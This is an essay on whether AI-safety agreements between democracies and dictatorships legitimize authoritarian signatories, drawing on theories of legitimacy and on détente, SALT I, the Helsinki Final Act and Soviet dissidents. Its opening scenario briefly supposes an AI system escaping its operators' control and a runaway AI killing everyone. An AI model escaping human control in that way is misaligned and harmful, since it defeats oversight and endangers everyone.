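# Do AI survival pacts legitimize authoritarian governments that sign them?

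## What it means for an agreement to legitimize a government

Advanced AI systems may cause disasters that no country could contain. Governments that fear this, including dictatorships, have a reason to agree on limits. A *survival pact* is an agreement between governments limited to preventing AI disasters that threaten all of them. A *thin pact* is an agreement with no terms on how its signatories treat their own citizens. A survival pact would be thin almost by definition, because it would cover only AI disasters and not abuses such as censorship or political imprisonment. Critics of détente, the easing of US-Soviet tension from roughly 1969 to 1979, charged that agreements with a dictatorship legitimize it. American talks with China about AI now face the same charge.

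Suppose a democracy and a dictatorship agree to let each other's inspectors into their largest data centers, and to warn each other immediately if an AI system escapes its operators' control. A week earlier, the dictatorship imprisoned a lawyer for publishing the names of political prisoners. Her colleague, a dissident living abroad, objects that the democracy has legitimized the lawyer's jailers. The democracy's foreign minister replies that the agreement has nothing to do with prisons, and that a runaway AI system would kill everyone, including the prisoners.

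The minister has not really answered the dissident, but it is hard to know what would count as an answer, because "legitimized" could mean at least four things.

### Four things a government can have or lack

*Moral legitimacy* is a government's right to rule, whether or not anyone believes it has that right. According to the philosopher Allen Buchanan's *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (2002), a government is morally legitimate if and only if it is morally justified in wielding political power.

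*Domestic legitimacy* is the belief of a government's own citizens and officials that it is entitled to rule. The sociologist Max Weber based his account of legitimacy entirely on this belief, without considering whether the government was in fact entitled to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that he thought this belief produces steadier behavior than self-interest or habit does.

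*International standing* is other governments' acceptance of a government as a normal partner, one they invite to summits and sell aircraft to. *Recognition* is the narrower, legal act of treating a government as entitled to speak for its state, or a border as valid. Recognition gives a state a set of rights, which *Recognizing States and Governments* (Naticchia, 2005) lists as territorial integrity, non-interference in internal affairs, the power to make treaties and, with some restrictions, the right to enforce law at home.

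Governments regularly have one kind of legitimacy without another. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party held power for decades and had real public support in years of economic growth, which gave it domestic legitimacy. On Buchanan's view it lacked moral legitimacy, because only a democratic government can be morally legitimate where democracy is possible. The government in Taipei wins free elections, but only about a dozen states recognize it. North Korea has a seat at the United Nations but very little standing. Richard Nixon's 1972 visit to Beijing greatly raised the standing of the People's Republic of China, but the United States did not recognize its government until 1979.

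Diplomats have worked to keep dealing with a government separate from recognizing it. *Some thoughts about recognition* describes the "unbroken practice" of United Nations members, under which a member could vote to seat the representative of a government it did not recognize without implying recognition. Recognition also does not certify that a government rules well. The Belfer Center's *Recognition organized hypocrisy once again* notes that several weak and poorly governed states gained recognition from other states after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up.

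### Why a signature cannot confer a right to rule

If legitimizing a government means giving it a moral right to rule, an AI survival pact probably does not legitimize the authoritarian governments that sign it. Philosophers disagree about where that right comes from. John Locke based it on the consent of the governed. John Rawls asked whether citizens could endorse the constitution for reasons they share, Jean-Jacques Rousseau required that they take part in making the laws, and Jeremy Bentham looked to whether the laws make them happier. In all of these accounts, the right depends on the people who live under the government, not on the foreign officials who sign a pact with it.

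A survival pact comes closer to legitimizing a government under some theories of legitimacy. Thomas Hobbes held that a sovereign is legitimate as long as it protects its subjects, and a ruler who averts an AI catastrophe has protected them. Joseph Raz held that an authority is justified when people do better by the reasons they already have if they follow its directives than if they follow their own judgment. A government that handles AI danger more competently than its citizens could might pass that test, at least for its orders about AI. Bernard Williams also put security first among political questions, but he thought a state must also justify *how* it provides security, which is difficult for a state that imprisons people who ask for a justification.

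The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports that Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter have more recently asked whether decisions made without democracy could be legitimate when the threat to citizens' lives is enormous, the evidence for what to do is robust enough, and the democratic process is failing to act. AI might one day meet the first two conditions. The third fits a dictatorship poorly, because a government that forbids a democratic process can't use that process's failure to justify its decisions.

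Even where these accounts help the regime, they credit it for protecting people rather than for signing. It would earn the same credit by shutting down its own dangerous project in secret. If neither side would stop alone, the protection exists only because of the pact, but that seems to me only a point about causes. The credit still attaches to the population's safety, and the lawyer's imprisonment still counts against the government on every view except something close to Hobbes's. Teng Li raises a more general worry about justifying states by the benefits they deliver. If the people's actual acceptance is left out, a state could unjustly annex a territory and then whitewash the annexation by providing good services there.

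Buchanan (2011), in *Reciprocal legitimation*, argues that a state's legitimacy toward its own citizens depends partly on whether its use of power respects the human rights of people elsewhere. On this view, a government is less legitimate if its reckless AI projects endanger the whole world, and a pact could help to reduce that danger. This would remove one objection to the government's rule but not the others. This is why it is safer to claim that a signature cannot create moral legitimacy on most accounts, rather than on all of them.

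In *Recognitional legitimacy and the state system* (1999), Buchanan defended a strict standard, under which a political entity that fails minimal requirements of justice has no claim to recognition as a state. As Naticchia reports the reasoning, recognition gives an unjust state a right against interference, which helps it go on coercing people unjustly and makes whoever granted the recognition an accomplice. This argument requires only that recognition help the state, not that it make the state morally legitimate.

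Naticchia rejects the strict standard and would recognize unjust states when cooperating with them is the best means to peace and justice. He argues mostly by counting the states that would be excluded. By his count, both Egypt and Israel failed the strict standard in 1978 and 1979, when they were making peace with each other. Even under a weaker standard, he adds, only four of the African countries that supplied United Nations peacekeepers in May 2004 would have qualified, and those four supplied about 18 percent of the African troops. He also notes that Buchanan requires less in his later work, for instance only credible efforts toward minimal justice.

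An AI pact with China would have little effect on this dispute, since the United States has recognized the Chinese government for decades. The form of the pact would matter more with a government that few others recognize. *Justice and Recognizing the Rights of States*, a reply to Buchanan, proposes separating the rights of states and judging each on its own, with legitimacy a matter of degree. A democracy could then limit how far a pact legitimizes a regime by treating it as able to make a binding promise about AI without conceding that its prisons are a purely internal matter.

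### The charge as a chain

What remains of the dissident's objection is a claim about consequences. The pact changes how other governments or the regime's own people treat the regime, and the regime comes out stronger. To *entrench* a regime is to make it more likely to last, or better able to repress. To *constrain* it is to make repression costlier for it, or to give its critics means they lacked. The charge that a pact entrenches can be broken into links:

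1. Signing raises the regime's international standing.
2. Higher standing raises its domestic legitimacy.
3. Alternatively, or as well, higher standing weakens outside pressure on it.
4. Because of greater domestic legitimacy or weaker pressure, the regime lasts longer or represses more.

Separating the links matters because people tend to offer evidence for one as if it settled the whole question. A photograph of two leaders shaking hands is evidence about a government's standing, but it tells us almost nothing about whether the regime is more secure. The whole chain is also less likely to hold than any single link. Suppose there is an even chance that the agreement raises the government's standing, an even chance that this gain then shifts either domestic belief or outside pressure, and an even chance that this shift then strengthens the regime. The chance that all three happen is 1/2 ×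 1/2 × 1/2, or one in eight. I made up these odds for illustration, and a one-in-eight chance of strengthening a brutal government may still be worth worrying about.

One could test whether signing raises a government's standing by comparing state visits, arms sales, seats on international bodies and votes on resolutions criticizing it before and after it signs. But governments prefer to sign with regimes whose standing is already rising, so this comparison would overstate the pact's effect. A better test would compare signatories with similar dictatorships whose negotiations collapsed for reasons unrelated to their standing, if enough exist.

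Domestic legitimacy is the hardest thing to observe. People in a dictatorship have good reason to hide their opinions from survey researchers, a problem political scientists call preference falsification. *The three pillars of stability* (Gerschewski 2013) proposes three substitutes: counts of protests, assessments by country experts, and systematic analysis of the claims rulers make to justify themselves. Gerschewski acknowledges that protests can reveal only a lack of legitimacy, and that a low count may just mean the police are good at preventing them. The rulers' claims would be useful for studying a pact. If state television leads with the pact for a month, the rulers evidently think it helps them, though they could be wrong about their audience. Better evidence would come from surveys that show news of the pact to a random half of respondents and use question formats that conceal each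 person's answer.

Outside pressure is easier to study because it comes from governments, many of which keep archives. Researchers can ask whether the democracy's diplomats raised the lawyer's case less often after the signing, whether sanctions lapsed, or whether officials shelved a report.

Researchers can study a pact's effects on governments by comparing how long regimes survive and how they score on measures of repression. The widely used Political Terror Scale bases its scores on the yearly reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. If the State Department criticized a treaty partner less harshly, the scale could show an improvement even if repression had not declined. Survival and repression should also be measured separately, because a regime that feels safer might release political prisoners and would then be both more durable and less repressive.

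There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that belief matters as much as the chain implies. Buchanan writes that a government may be effective even if citizens don't think its word is itself a reason to obey, and that he knew of no evidence that they must think so. Gerschewski, however, thinks political scientists miss an important cause when they leave legitimacy out. He points to East Germany, where citizens saw a growing gap between official ideals and daily life before the state collapsed, and to Tunisia and Egypt in the Arab Spring. But he concedes that these cases are anecdotal and that no one had yet compared cases systematically.

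### Entrenchment without belief

A pact could entrench a regime without changing its standing or anyone's belief in its legitimacy. This is another weakness in the chain, and it should worry defenders of a pact more than its critics.

Gerschewski attributes the survival of autocracies to three supports. *Legitimation* is the process of gaining support from the population. *Repression* is the actual or threatened use of physical sanctions to punish and deter people. *Co-optation* is the ability to tie strategically important people, such as generals and business leaders, to the ruling elite. In a later book, *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, he writes that each addresses a different threat, since rulers legitimize themselves to control the masses, repress the opposition so that it cannot organize, and co-opt rivals within the elite.

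Outside resources can strengthen any of the three. A pact might give a dictatorship foreign equipment and training for detecting dangerous uses of computing power. Its security ministry could then use them against dissidents, which would make repression easier. Or the pact might create a licensing office for large data centers, and the ruler could give the best posts and licenses to officers whose loyalty he doubts. Both could happen without any citizen thinking better of the government or even having heard of the agreement.

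How long such help lasts depends on whether the support it provides reinforces itself. Usually it does not, and the support collapses when the resources run out, which Gerschewski compares to a man spinning plates. A democracy that supplied the resources could therefore end the support by withdrawing them, although one that signed out of fear of catastrophe may be reluctant to carry out that threat. In rarer cases, the support reinforces itself and would survive the withdrawal of help. For example, each new police post can make the existing posts more useful, as he thinks happened for a time in North Korea at the end of the 1950s.

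His framework is a theory illustrated with examples, and later statistical tests found that it explained only a limited amount about autocracies with competitive elections. It is still useful for identifying possible effects of a pact, including some that could hurt the regime. He counts foreign threats among the sources of popular support, because people rally around their rulers when they feel endangered. A pact that makes the old enemy look like a partner might reduce that support. He also holds that rulers lose legitimacy when people see a gap between official promises and the life around them. A thin pact gives critics less to use than the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 did, because the Act included promises about human rights. The imprisoned lawyer would find no promise in a thin pact that her government had broken by jailing her.

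## 1972 to 1975: the charge that détente legitimized Moscow

Critics first made this charge about the documents that Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet Communist Party's general secretary, signed in Moscow in the last week of May 1972. Two of them made up SALT I, a narrow pact produced by the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defenses against missiles, and an Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The freeze took effect on 3 October, after Congress approved it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' online copy of the *Interim Agreement* (1972).

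On 29 May the two leaders also signed a declaration of twelve "Basic Principles" for relations between their countries. Soviet officials drafted it, and the Americans accepted it without significant changes, according to American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy*. The first principle in the American Presidency Project's *Text of the "Basic Principles of Relations"* is that the nuclear age leaves no alternative to "peaceful coexistence," and that differences of ideology and social system are no obstacle to normal relations based on sovereignty, equality, non-interference in internal affairs and mutual advantage. In the third principle, the two governments accepted a special responsibility for preventing conflicts and promised to promote conditions in which no country suffers outside interference in its internal affairs.

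This wording gave Moscow things that a limit on missiles could not. An American president had signed a text affirming equality with a government that Washington had refused to recognize until 1933. "Peaceful coexistence" was a term of Soviet doctrine, where it meant competing with capitalism, and carrying on the ideological struggle against it, by means short of war. Soviet diplomats could cite the words on non-interference when an American brought up a prisoner. Four days after the signing, the two countries' ambassadors to the United Nations asked the president of the Security Council to circulate the declaration as an official document (Malik and Bush, 1972, *Letter Dated 2 June 1972*).

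SALT I did not mention Soviet prisons. The Basic Principles went further by promising non-interference, which a Soviet official could read as a promise not to bring up the prisons. A narrow AI survival pact does not need such a clause and is easier to defend without one.

### Sakharov's condition

The physicist Andrei Sakharov helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the Soviet government's best-known critic. In the summer of 1973 he told a Swedish correspondent, Olle Stenholm, that the outside world had apparently decided to accept the Soviet "rules of the game." In August a deputy procurator-general warned him about his meetings with foreigners. Sakharov responded by inviting about thirty Western correspondents to his flat.

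On 21 August 1973, Sakharov warned that détente on Moscow's terms, without democratization, would be dangerous, according to *About Sakharov, Dec ’73* (1973), an issue of A Chronicle of Current Events, the bulletin that Soviet dissidents typed and passed from hand to hand. He said it would relieve the Soviet Union of economic problems it could not solve alone and so free it to build up its strength. A disarmed world would then face a powerful state that hid everything from outsiders behind "the mask of a love of peace."

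Sakharov supported détente. In the memoirs that *Time* magazine excerpted as *Sakharov*, he recalled telling the correspondents that he did so because it reduced the risk of war. But he wanted the West to deny Moscow military superiority and press for a more open Soviet society.

Efrem Yankelevich, who worked with Sakharov for many years, finds three arguments behind this position. First, a state that threatens its own citizens will also threaten its neighbors. Second, citizens with rights can oversee foreign policy and military spending, and they will not let a government militarize the economy in peacetime. Third, when people and information move freely, a government is less able to prepare aggression in secret, so other countries have less reason to distrust it.

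These arguments aren't equally strong. American voters had rights and a free press, yet they tolerated an enormous nuclear arsenal. The argument from secrecy is harder to dismiss, because it links human rights to verification, which means checking that the other party keeps an agreement. It was weakest against SALT I, because satellites could count missile silos without help from any Soviet citizen. It would be stronger against an agreement to limit something that satellites cannot see.

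Sakharov worried that outside resources would make the Soviet Union stronger while leaving it just as closed. His charge did not depend on what Soviet citizens believed about their government.

On 28 August Soviet newspapers began to carry a letter in which forty members of the Academy of Sciences censured Sakharov for statements against the policy of détente. Similar letters from writers' unions, steelworkers and milkmaids followed. Sixteen political prisoners in a camp in the Perm region wrote that the signatures on such letters made it easier for their jailers to torment them. The New Republic's *Detente and Dissent* reported that repression was growing that year as the Kremlin tried to show its people that better relations abroad did not mean relaxation at home. A writer in The New York Review of Books thought that Nixon and Brezhnev's limited détente had become an obstacle to democratization.

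This is evidence that repression and détente rose together, which is weaker than evidence that one caused the other. There is also evidence from the same weeks that détente restrained the Soviet government by giving it something to lose. The American National Academy of Sciences cabled its Soviet counterpart that harassing Sakharov would severely damage scientific exchange, which Moscow badly wanted. *Time* reported that the ten-day campaign stopped abruptly after this and other protests, and that *Izvestia* printed assurances meant to protect the European security talks about to open in Geneva. However, the *Chronicle of Current Events* reports that the campaign soon flared up again, on 18 September.

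Some defenders of détente hoped that trade and contact would loosen the Soviet system without any pressure. The dissident Roy Medvedev answered in *Problems of Democratization and Detente* that trade and contact did not automatically bring democratic freedoms or respect for civil rights.

Alexander Solzhenitsyn made the harsher version of the charge. The Soviet government had expelled the novelist in February 1974 after threatening him with treason charges over his writings about its prisons. In July 1975, as President Gerald Ford prepared to leave for the Helsinki summit, Solzhenitsyn called Ford's position a "betrayal of Eastern Europe," according to the historian Sarah Snyder's *Jerry, Don't Go* (2009). Sakharov had named conditions that a Western government could try to meet, but Solzhenitsyn was objecting that Ford was bargaining away the people of Eastern Europe, and better terms on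 missiles or trade would not have answered that objection.

### Kissinger's reply and the emigration figures

Henry Kissinger, who ran American foreign policy under Nixon and Ford, had two replies. The first was that critics had misunderstood détente's purpose. "Our concern with detente has been directed to moderate Soviet foreign policy behavior," he said early in 1974 (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, *Success Claimed on Soviet Emigration*). That September he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that avoiding nuclear war came first (JTA, *Kissinger Says Settlement on Soviet Emigration Issue is Within Sight*). Like the foreign minister's reply to the dissident, this gives a reason to sign but doesn't show that signing does no harm.

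His other reply was that private requests did more for Soviet citizens than public demands, and his example was Soviet Jews, who were routinely refused permission to emigrate. By his account in the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Kissinger*, the Nixon administration raised the subject privately in 1969 as a humanitarian matter, and emigration rose from 700 a year to nearly 40,000 in 1972. The administration also submitted several hundred hardship cases, with some success, and kept quiet about the results so that people could keep leaving.

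Then the Soviet government put a tax on emigrants. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, and Representative Charles Vanik of Ohio responded by proposing to withhold normal trade terms (most-favored-nation status) from the Soviet Union unless it allowed free emigration. Sakharov backed them in an open letter to Congress. He regarded the right to leave one's country as the key to an open society, because a government has to treat its citizens with some care if they can leave. He also wanted to set a precedent at the start of détente, before habits formed.

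JTA's *Kissinger Appeals to Congress* describes letters of 18 October 1974 in which Kissinger and Jackson recorded an understanding that Moscow would stop obstructing emigration in return for trade benefits and credits. Congress passed the amendment as part of the Trade Act, which Ford signed in January 1975. But that month Moscow announced that the 1972 trade agreement would not come into force.

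The figures below come from three articles in *The Forward*, an American Jewish newspaper, and from Yankelevich. The 1970 figure is from *‘American Concern’ Enabled Exodus*, the 1971 and 1972 figures are from the newspaper's account of Kissinger's own statement, and the 1973 and 1979 figures are from *How Kissinger Saved the Jews*. The 1974 and 1975 figures are from Yankelevich.

| Year | Jewish emigrants from the Soviet Union |
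|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,027 |
| 1971 | nearly 13,000 |
| 1972 | 32,000 |
| 1973 | 35,000 |
| 1974 | 20,000 |
| 1975 | 13,000 |
| 1979 | 51,000 |

The counts are rough and do not all agree. The first *Forward* article gives a yearly average of 20,516 for 1971 to 1974, or about 82,000 in total, but the table adds up to about 100,000 for the same years. Kissinger's numbers are high. He put the total for Nixon's first term at more than 100,000, but the table gives about 46,000 for 1970 to 1972.

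Kissinger was right about the direction. Emigration rose steeply while he was asking in private, and it was much lower in the year after the amendment became law. He later said in San Francisco that Congress's open linkage had "sharply reduced Soviet emigration," as quoted in JTA's *Kissinger Congress Approval of Trade Act*. But the biggest fall in the table, more than 40 percent, came in 1974, before the amendment was law. The amendment could still be to blame, since it was pending throughout that year's talks and Moscow may have held people back as a bargaining chip. The 1979 figure is harder to reconcile with his claim, because the law was still in force and more Jews left than in any year of his quiet diplomacy. *How Kissinger Saved the Jews*, which mostly takes his side, attributes this to a disastrous harvest that made Moscow want American grain. It adds that the number fell to 1,400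 a year under Ronald Reagan.

So the exits seem to have followed what Moscow wanted from Washington at the time. Either quiet requests or open conditions could explain that pattern, and seven numbers are too few to distinguish between them. Public protest abroad was also growing in the early 1970s, so even the rise was not due to private diplomacy alone.

Yankelevich thinks the Soviet leaders were willing to let several hundred thousand Jews leave as a gesture of good will, but unwilling to grant every citizen the right to leave. Quiet diplomacy obtained the gesture. This was worth a great deal to the people who got out, but it gave refused applicants no written commitment to show officials. The amendment sought the right but did not secure it, and by Brezhnev's account it lost the United States two billion dollars in contracts, which went to Europe and Japan. The West was not united, as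 Sakharov had warned it would have to be to press Moscow effectively.

### How human rights got into the Final Act

Moscow had wanted a conference on European security since 1954, and this gave Western European diplomats another source of leverage. The Second World War had ended without a general peace treaty, and the Soviet government wanted other countries to accept the borders of 1945 and the existence of East Germany. British officials suspected that it also hoped to slow Western European integration and weaken NATO.

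Western governments were at first inclined to refuse the conference. Roger Beetham, a British diplomat in Helsinki, recalls in Kandiah and Staerck's *The Helsinki Negotiations* (2006) that his colleague Crispin Tickell saw that the West could instead agree to it in exchange for concessions on human rights.

Preparatory talks opened near Helsinki on 22 November 1972. Soviet officials wanted to settle the conference's agenda, date and place in a week and a half, but the talks lasted 199 days. The British sent young first secretaries, who annoyed the Soviet ambassadors with their junior rank and even more with their questions. The delegate George Walden remembered asking, "Why don't you have freedom of information?" According to the History of Government blog's *Preparing for Helsinki* (2020), written by Foreign Office historians, the most important tactic was the Western governments' refusal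 to commit to a conference until the preparatory talks had produced an agenda worth having.

In January 1973 the Eastern delegations accepted a plan to sort proposals into numbered "baskets," with committees working out the details of each. This kept the subjects Moscow disliked from disappearing into a general declaration. For months the Soviet side insisted that everything on human contacts and information be subject to the principle of non-interference, which would have deprived those provisions of their force. It dropped that demand on 17 May 1973.

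The main negotiations ran in Geneva from September 1973 to July 1975. Moscow wanted the principles on borders agreed quickly, so Western delegates were prepared to slow that committee down until they got movement on travel and information. Keith Hamilton, a Foreign Office historian, calls this method "competing procrastination" in his paper for Kandiah and Staerck's volume. Brezhnev wanted a summit by the summer of 1975, and the delay began to put pressure on Moscow. That spring Michael Alexander, one of the British negotiators, proposed offering the Soviet side a single package. Moscow could make substantial concessions immediately, with an assurance that the West would ask for no more, or wait indefinitely. Kissinger put the package to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who accepted it.

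Kissinger had been little help before that. He feared that a dispute over human rights would get in the way of more important agreements, according to Yale Richmond, a former American cultural officer in Moscow. The American delegation had instructions to support its allies without confronting the Soviets. In 1974 Washington pressed the Europeans to draw up a short list of their minimum demands, and they refused. Tickell complained that Kissinger wanted stability and détente "for their own sakes."

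The rights clauses exist because Moscow wanted the conference more than the Western Europeans, who could have done without it. Governments that expect a catastrophe if the talks fail can't bargain in quite the same way.

### What the text says

The result was a document of about 40,000 words. Its first basket contains ten principles for relations between states and some modest military measures, such as advance notice of large maneuvers. The second covers trade, science and the environment.

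Under Principle VII the signatories undertake to respect human rights and fundamental freedoms, including freedom of thought, conscience, religion and belief. They also confirm the individual's right to know and act on his rights. Basket III turns some of this into administrative detail, covering family reunification, visas, marriages between citizens of different states, the sale of foreign newspapers, and the working conditions of journalists. It is much easier to check whether a ministry has answered a wife's application to join her husband than whether a government has kept a general promise to respect freedom.

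The signatories regard one another's frontiers as inviolable, meaning that they will not attack them or seize territory across them. Moscow had wanted this without qualification, but another clause allows states to change their frontiers by peaceful means and by agreement. West Germany needed that clause to keep reunification possible. In March 1974 the West Germans gave up their demand that the two statements appear together. This dismayed the British, who thought peaceful change was the West's only real bargaining chip. Delegates argued about the position and punctuation of the peaceful-change clause almost until the summit.

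The principle on non-intervention bars states from intervening, directly or indirectly, in matters within another state's domestic jurisdiction. Moscow could cite this against Americans who complained about its prisons. But the principle applies regardless of the relations between the states, so it also protects allies from each other. In 1968 the Soviet Union had invaded its ally Czechoslovakia and claimed a right to do so. Hamilton reads the principles as an implicit rejection of that claim, known as the Brezhnev Doctrine. Another provision recognizes each state's right to belong or not to belong to an alliance. Edward Lucas, writing for CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, calls it the "Hamlet Clause." Soviet diplomats also tried hard to repeat their 1972 success with the phrase "peaceful coexistence," but Western negotiators kept it out.

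The Final Act is a political commitment, not a treaty, and no court could enforce it. This weakened the promises on frontiers just as much as those on human rights, though many critics took it as proof that the human-rights promises were worthless.

Two of the Final Act's last provisions got little attention at the time. Each government undertook to publish the whole text and make it known as widely as possible. The signatories also agreed to meet at Belgrade in 1977 to discuss how they had carried it out, which meant that a government would have to take part in a meeting with thirty-four others, some of whom would ask about its prisoners. SALT I had a private commission for complaints about missiles, and the Basic Principles had no follow-up of this kind.

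### The summer of 1975

Few Americans knew any of this when Ford announced that he would go to Helsinki. The administration had spent two years playing down the talks, partly because it feared that voters who thought the Cold War was over would stop paying for troops in Europe. The timing was also unlucky, since Saigon had fallen in April and critics of détente were looking for a target.

Snyder's study is the fullest account of what followed. In a sample of White House letters on the subject, 558 opposed the agreement and 32 supported it. People who write to a president don't represent the whole public, and organizations of Polish, Baltic, Ukrainian and Hungarian Americans were campaigning hard, so the ratio of about seventeen to one is a better measure of anger than of public opinion. Some leaders of these organizations compared the trip to Yalta, the 1945 conference at which, in their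 view, Franklin Roosevelt had handed Eastern Europe to Stalin. Jewish groups were worried about emigration.

Reagan, preparing to challenge Ford for the Republican nomination, said the Helsinki trip put an American "stamp of approval on Russia's enslavement of the captive nations." Jackson called the agreement one-sided and said there were times when a president ought to stay home. *The Wall Street Journal* ran an editorial headed "Jerry, Don't Go," which, according to Richmond, called the conference purely a symbol of Soviet hegemony in Eastern Europe. *The New York Times* wrote that Moscow would get what it wanted at once, while the West would wait years to learn whether the Soviet promises meant anything.

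George Ball, who had been under secretary of state to Kennedy and Johnson, made the most careful version of the argument. He accepted that the United States should not start a world war over Prague, but said it was "quite another" thing "to drink toasts to the division of Europe." He accepted the restraint needed for survival and objected only to the ceremony around it. A critic of an AI pact could make the same objection, and telling him that the danger is real would not answer it, because he already agrees.

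A few newspapers disagreed with the rest. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that some people thought the declaration was worthwhile because it set a code of conduct that Moscow could not ignore "without being called to account."

Ford answered the charge on 25 July, when he told sixteen ethnic leaders and seven members of Congress at the White House that the United States had never recognized the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania and was not doing so now. He said the Final Act could improve lives in Eastern Europe if it succeeded and would leave the United States and Europe little worse off if it failed. He regarded the language on peaceful change of borders as a Western victory. At Helsinki he told Brezhnev and the other leaders that history would judge them "not by the promises we make, but by the promises we keep."

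The message did not get through, partly because of the administration's own actions. The prepared text of Ford's departure speech on 26 July included a sentence on the Baltic states. Kissinger was furious, thinking it would insult the Soviets, and Ford left it out, but reporters already had the original text. The omission revived the suspicions that the previous day's meeting had calmed.

### Where the critics were wrong, and where the text cannot help

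The critics were wrong about recognition. No clause of the Final Act accepts the annexation of the Baltic states. The signatories agreed that frontiers were inviolable, but a promise not to attack a frontier does not concede that it is lawful. The Final Act also wasn't a treaty, so it could hardly have transferred legal title. The United States kept its policy of non-recognition until the three countries regained their independence in 1991.

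The critics also overstated how much was new. West Germany had accepted the postwar borders in treaties with Moscow and Warsaw in 1970, before the conference began. Kissinger went further than he needed to when he said the borders "were legally established long ago," but his claim was closer to the facts than "Super Yalta," the columnist William Safire's name for the summit. Snyder thinks the administration's failure to explain this to the public was among its worst.

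But Reagan and the *Journal* were mainly talking about Moscow's standing, which the wording of a clause could not settle. Thirty-five delegations, most of them led by heads of state or government, had come to a meeting that Moscow had sought for two decades. Brezhnev had put a great deal of personal prestige into it. Kissinger warned Ford beforehand that the solemnity of the occasion would favor the Soviet Union, which had a simple message, that peace had arrived. The Western message, that the results were modest and the test lay in the future, was harder to turn into a slogan.

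Five weeks after the summit, Sir Terence Garvey, Britain's ambassador in Moscow, assessed the Soviet gains in a dispatch that Hamilton quotes in Kandiah and Staerck. He did not expect the clause on peaceful change or the document's lack of legal force to trouble the Soviet leaders much. He thought they would treat the Western signatures as confirmation that NATO would not try to change the map of Eastern Europe, and that they wanted Eastern Europeans to take note, "in case anyone there had been hoping for change." They had also gained a success to use in propaganda at home and a stock of quotations to use against the "enemies of détente" in the West. Garvey was among the most skeptical British observers, but he granted that the document was very different from early Soviet proposals and that Moscow was showing concern about difficulties the document might cause.

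His dispatch supports the claim that the summit raised Moscow's standing, but it shows much less about domestic legitimacy. It records what the Soviet leaders meant to do with the summit, and an ambassador had no way to find out whether ordinary Soviet citizens thought any better of their government because of it. The North American press also helped spread the Soviet interpretation. Harold Russell, who defended the Final Act in a law journal in 1976, complained that Moscow had recovered through press coverage nearly everything it had failed to get in the negotiations. Each editorial that said the United States had approved Soviet rule in Eastern Europe made it a little easier for Moscow to claim that approval.

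The better evidence for the charge concerns outside pressure. When the labor federation AFL-CIO invited Ford to a banquet for Solzhenitsyn on 30 June 1975, the State Department advised him to decline and to send nobody in his place, partly for fear of offending Moscow. National Security Council staff thought a meeting might be an "insult" to the Soviet Union. Ford's press secretary blamed a crowded schedule for his absence, but reporters pointed out that the president had found time for the soccer player Pelé. Counting the sentence missing from the departure speech, American officials twice within a month held something back to protect the relationship, without Moscow having to ask. Ford's aide Max Friedersdorf doubted that the caution was necessary, and wrote that a détente too fragile to survive a meeting with Solzhenitsyn would "fall on some other account."

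But pressure from outside the administration grew. Newspapers and members of Congress talked about the Baltic states and Soviet dissidents all summer, largely because the president was being careful. It's hard to say whether Moscow faced less criticism overall or only less from the White House.

Ford could not have denied Brezhnev his summit by staying home, either, because the Western European leaders were going. He also feared that an American absence would split the alliance. He could have withheld only his own signature and handshake, though those were the ones Brezhnev valued most.

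To publicize the Final Act as a success, the Soviet government had to publish its text. It and its allies printed the Act in full, as they had promised, so Soviet citizens could read in their own newspapers that Brezhnev had signed Principle VII, on respect for human rights. In May 1976, a small group in Moscow announced that it would monitor Soviet compliance with that principle.

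## 1975 to 1982: dissidents use the Final Act and governments respond

Before 1975 the Soviet government said almost nothing at home about the human-rights documents it had signed, and printed them only in special editions with very small circulations. In August 1975 it broke with this practice by printing the Final Act in the newspapers. Ludmilla Alexeyeva, a Moscow dissident who later went into exile, described what followed in *Soviet Dissent* (1984), one chapter of which is online as the National Security Archive's *The Human Rights Movement During Detente*. She thinks the leaders took the risk because the KGB, the Soviet security police, believed it had already defeated the dissidents.

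Alexeyeva writes that readers were stunned because they had never heard that their government had human rights obligations to other countries. Some people began to quote the Final Act in their appeals when officials refused them something they badly needed. Nobody organized this. Alexeyeva gives no figures, so it is hard to know how common it was.

Experienced dissidents were less impressed, and most of them thought the Final Act was a step back from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the two United Nations covenants that turned it into treaty law. The physicist Yuri Orlov disagreed. He had lost one job in 1956 for appealing to the government to change, and another after writing to Brezhnev in 1973. He had concluded that Soviet leaders would listen to their own citizens only through an intermediary. The United Nations had not served as one, because it had never answered the constant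 appeals an earlier dissident group had sent it since 1969.

Orlov noticed that the signatories of the Final Act had made respect for human rights part of keeping the peace. On that reading, the other signatories had a legitimate interest in a prisoner in a Soviet camp and could raise the case at the 1977 Belgrade meeting.

On 12 May 1976, Orlov announced the Moscow Helsinki Group at a press conference that Sakharov had called. It was the first *Helsinki group*, meaning a citizens' group that recorded its own government's breaches of the Final Act. Eleven people signed the founding statement, including Alexeyeva, Sakharov's wife Elena Bonner, and Anatoly Shcharansky, who was campaigning for the right of Jews to emigrate. They promised to keep to the humanitarian clauses, accept complaints from citizens, and share what they compiled with the public and the signatory governments. Three days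 later the authorities warned Orlov that he would feel the full force of the law if the group became active.

### A report on Baptist children

For example, one of the first reports by Orlov's group, Document No. 5, described how Soviet authorities were taking children away from Baptist and Seventh-day Adventist parents who taught them religion. The group drew on a bulletin about the persecution of the Baptist church, which an organization of Baptist prisoners' relatives already produced and regularly shared with the group. The report presented the church's grievance as a breach of the Final Act, which thirty-five governments had signed. After the report went abroad, foreign radio stations broadcast the story into the Soviet Union. By Alexeyeva's account, millions of Soviet citizens first learned of the practice from these broadcasts.

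Believers of other faiths then began to bring their own cases. Pentecostals traveled regularly to Moscow to meet the group, and both they and the Adventists began keeping systematic records of violations in their communities. Ivan Kareysha, a farmer from the Vitebsk region, also came to the group because his collective farm had expelled him for complaining about local officials.

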